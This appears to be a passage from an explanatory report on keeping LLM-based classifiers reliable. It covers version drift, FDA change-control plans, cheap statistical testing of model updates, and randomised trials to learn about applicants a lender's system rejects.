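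More specific model names reduce this risk but may not remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used the most specific name the model's provider offered and still found differences between June and August. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs later. It also began to refuse two questions about veterinary care. The paper recommends recording dates and the answers to a fixed set of test cases, along with the model's name.

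Specialised moderation services may be steadier than general-purpose models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that refusals by OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek's models changed over time, sometimes without public notice, while OpenAI's dedicated moderation service stayed constant between announced updates.

A small set of fixed test cases can reveal such changes. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

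### How regulators and developers handle planned changes

Regulators of medical devices face the same problem. A maker who has to seek approval for every change may leave a faulty system in place, but one who can change it freely may sell a system that nobody has checked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a middle course called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan cover:

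- the changes the maker intends to make to the device
- how the maker will develop, test and introduce them
- what effect they are likely to have

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission. A hospital classifier built on a rented model is hard to fit into this scheme, because its maker can't describe changes in advance if the model's provider hasn't announced them.

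Testing an update also takes less work than it may seem. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out that cases on which the old and new versions agree don't affect the difference in their error rates, whatever the right answer is. Suppose the two versions give different Yes-or-No labels to 300 of 10,000 posts. Reviewers need to check only those 300. If the new version is right on 180 and the old one on 120, the new version labels 60 more posts correctly, which raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

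In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) reduce the work further by letting reviewers stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive. Stopping an ordinary significance test at its first positive result makes false alarms more likely, so their method treats the test as a series of bets against a claim, such as "the update is no improvement". If the claim is true, none of the bets is favourable, so the chance that a stake of $1 ever grows to $40 is at most one in 40. The method runs four such tests to decide whether the update raised accuracy, lowered it or left it about the same. With a $40 target for each test, the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%.

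An update that passes may still harm some people. In the example, 120 posts that used to get the right label now get the wrong one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict such cases so that software could send them to the old model. They showed that this can work in principle, but they found no warning sign that was best for every update. The platform would also have to keep both models running.

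### Learning from people the system would refuse

A lender with a fixed screening system never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid. If it retrains the system on its own records, it has repayment data only for people the old version approved. Jain and colleagues note that always choosing the same candidates can stop decision-makers from learning, and that an early refusal can count against a person later. For example, someone who never got a first loan has no repayment history to show the next lender.

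The lender can fill this gap with a randomised trial. Suppose it has 1,000 rejected applicants, approves 50 of them at random, and 15 of the 50 repay. The estimated repayment rate for the whole group is 30%, with a standard error of:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065

In the trial, 15 people repaid and 35 defaulted, a repayment rate of 30%. The standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 17% to 43%. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $1,000, lending breaks even at a repayment rate of 50%, so the trial supports rejecting the group as a whole. The trial costs the lender $20,000, and some of the people who defaulted may now have debts and a worse credit record.

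If 35 of the 50 had repaid, the lender would have learned that it was giving up about $400,000 for every 1,000 people it rejected.

A trial of this size can give only rough estimates for smaller groups. If ten of the 50 came from one town, the standard error for that town would be about 14 points at the same repayment rate. Halving the standard error for the whole group would take 200 approvals and cost about $80,000 at the same default rate.

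Sampling the model's answers would be a poor substitute for a trial, because the applicants the lender knows least about may have almost no chance of approval. To estimate the rate for the whole group, the lender would also need to know each applicant's chance of approval, so that someone approved with a 1% chance could represent 100 similar people. A separate random draw among rejected applicants avoids both problems.

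A trial is unnecessary when refused cases can still be checked. For example, a platform can have reviewers read a random sample of the posts it removed, without putting any back. Some decisions are too serious for a trial. A hospital can't send home 50 randomly chosen patients whom its classifier rates as urgent to see how many were really ill. It can instead compare the ratings with later diagnoses, though treatment may change what those diagnoses show. A lender can limit the harm of a trial by offering small loans and excluding applicants whom a default would ruin, but it then learns nothing from the trial about the people it excludes.

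### Where the conflict is real

Of the three abilities, only learning from refused cases can require treating identical people differently at the same time. For example, a random draw might give a loan to only one of two applicants with the same record. A designed trial limits this inequality by fixing the number of places, the odds and the end date in advance. Unlike a lottery held for fairness, the trial need not continue once the lender has its estimate.

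Updating a classifier creates a milder conflict, because it may treat people differently before and after the change. A user whose post was removed on Monday may see the same text stay up on Tuesday. If the platform updates on announced dates, the same system judges everyone in a given period. The platform should also store the model version, prompt and threshold with each decision, so that it can find earlier removals that a new version would reverse.
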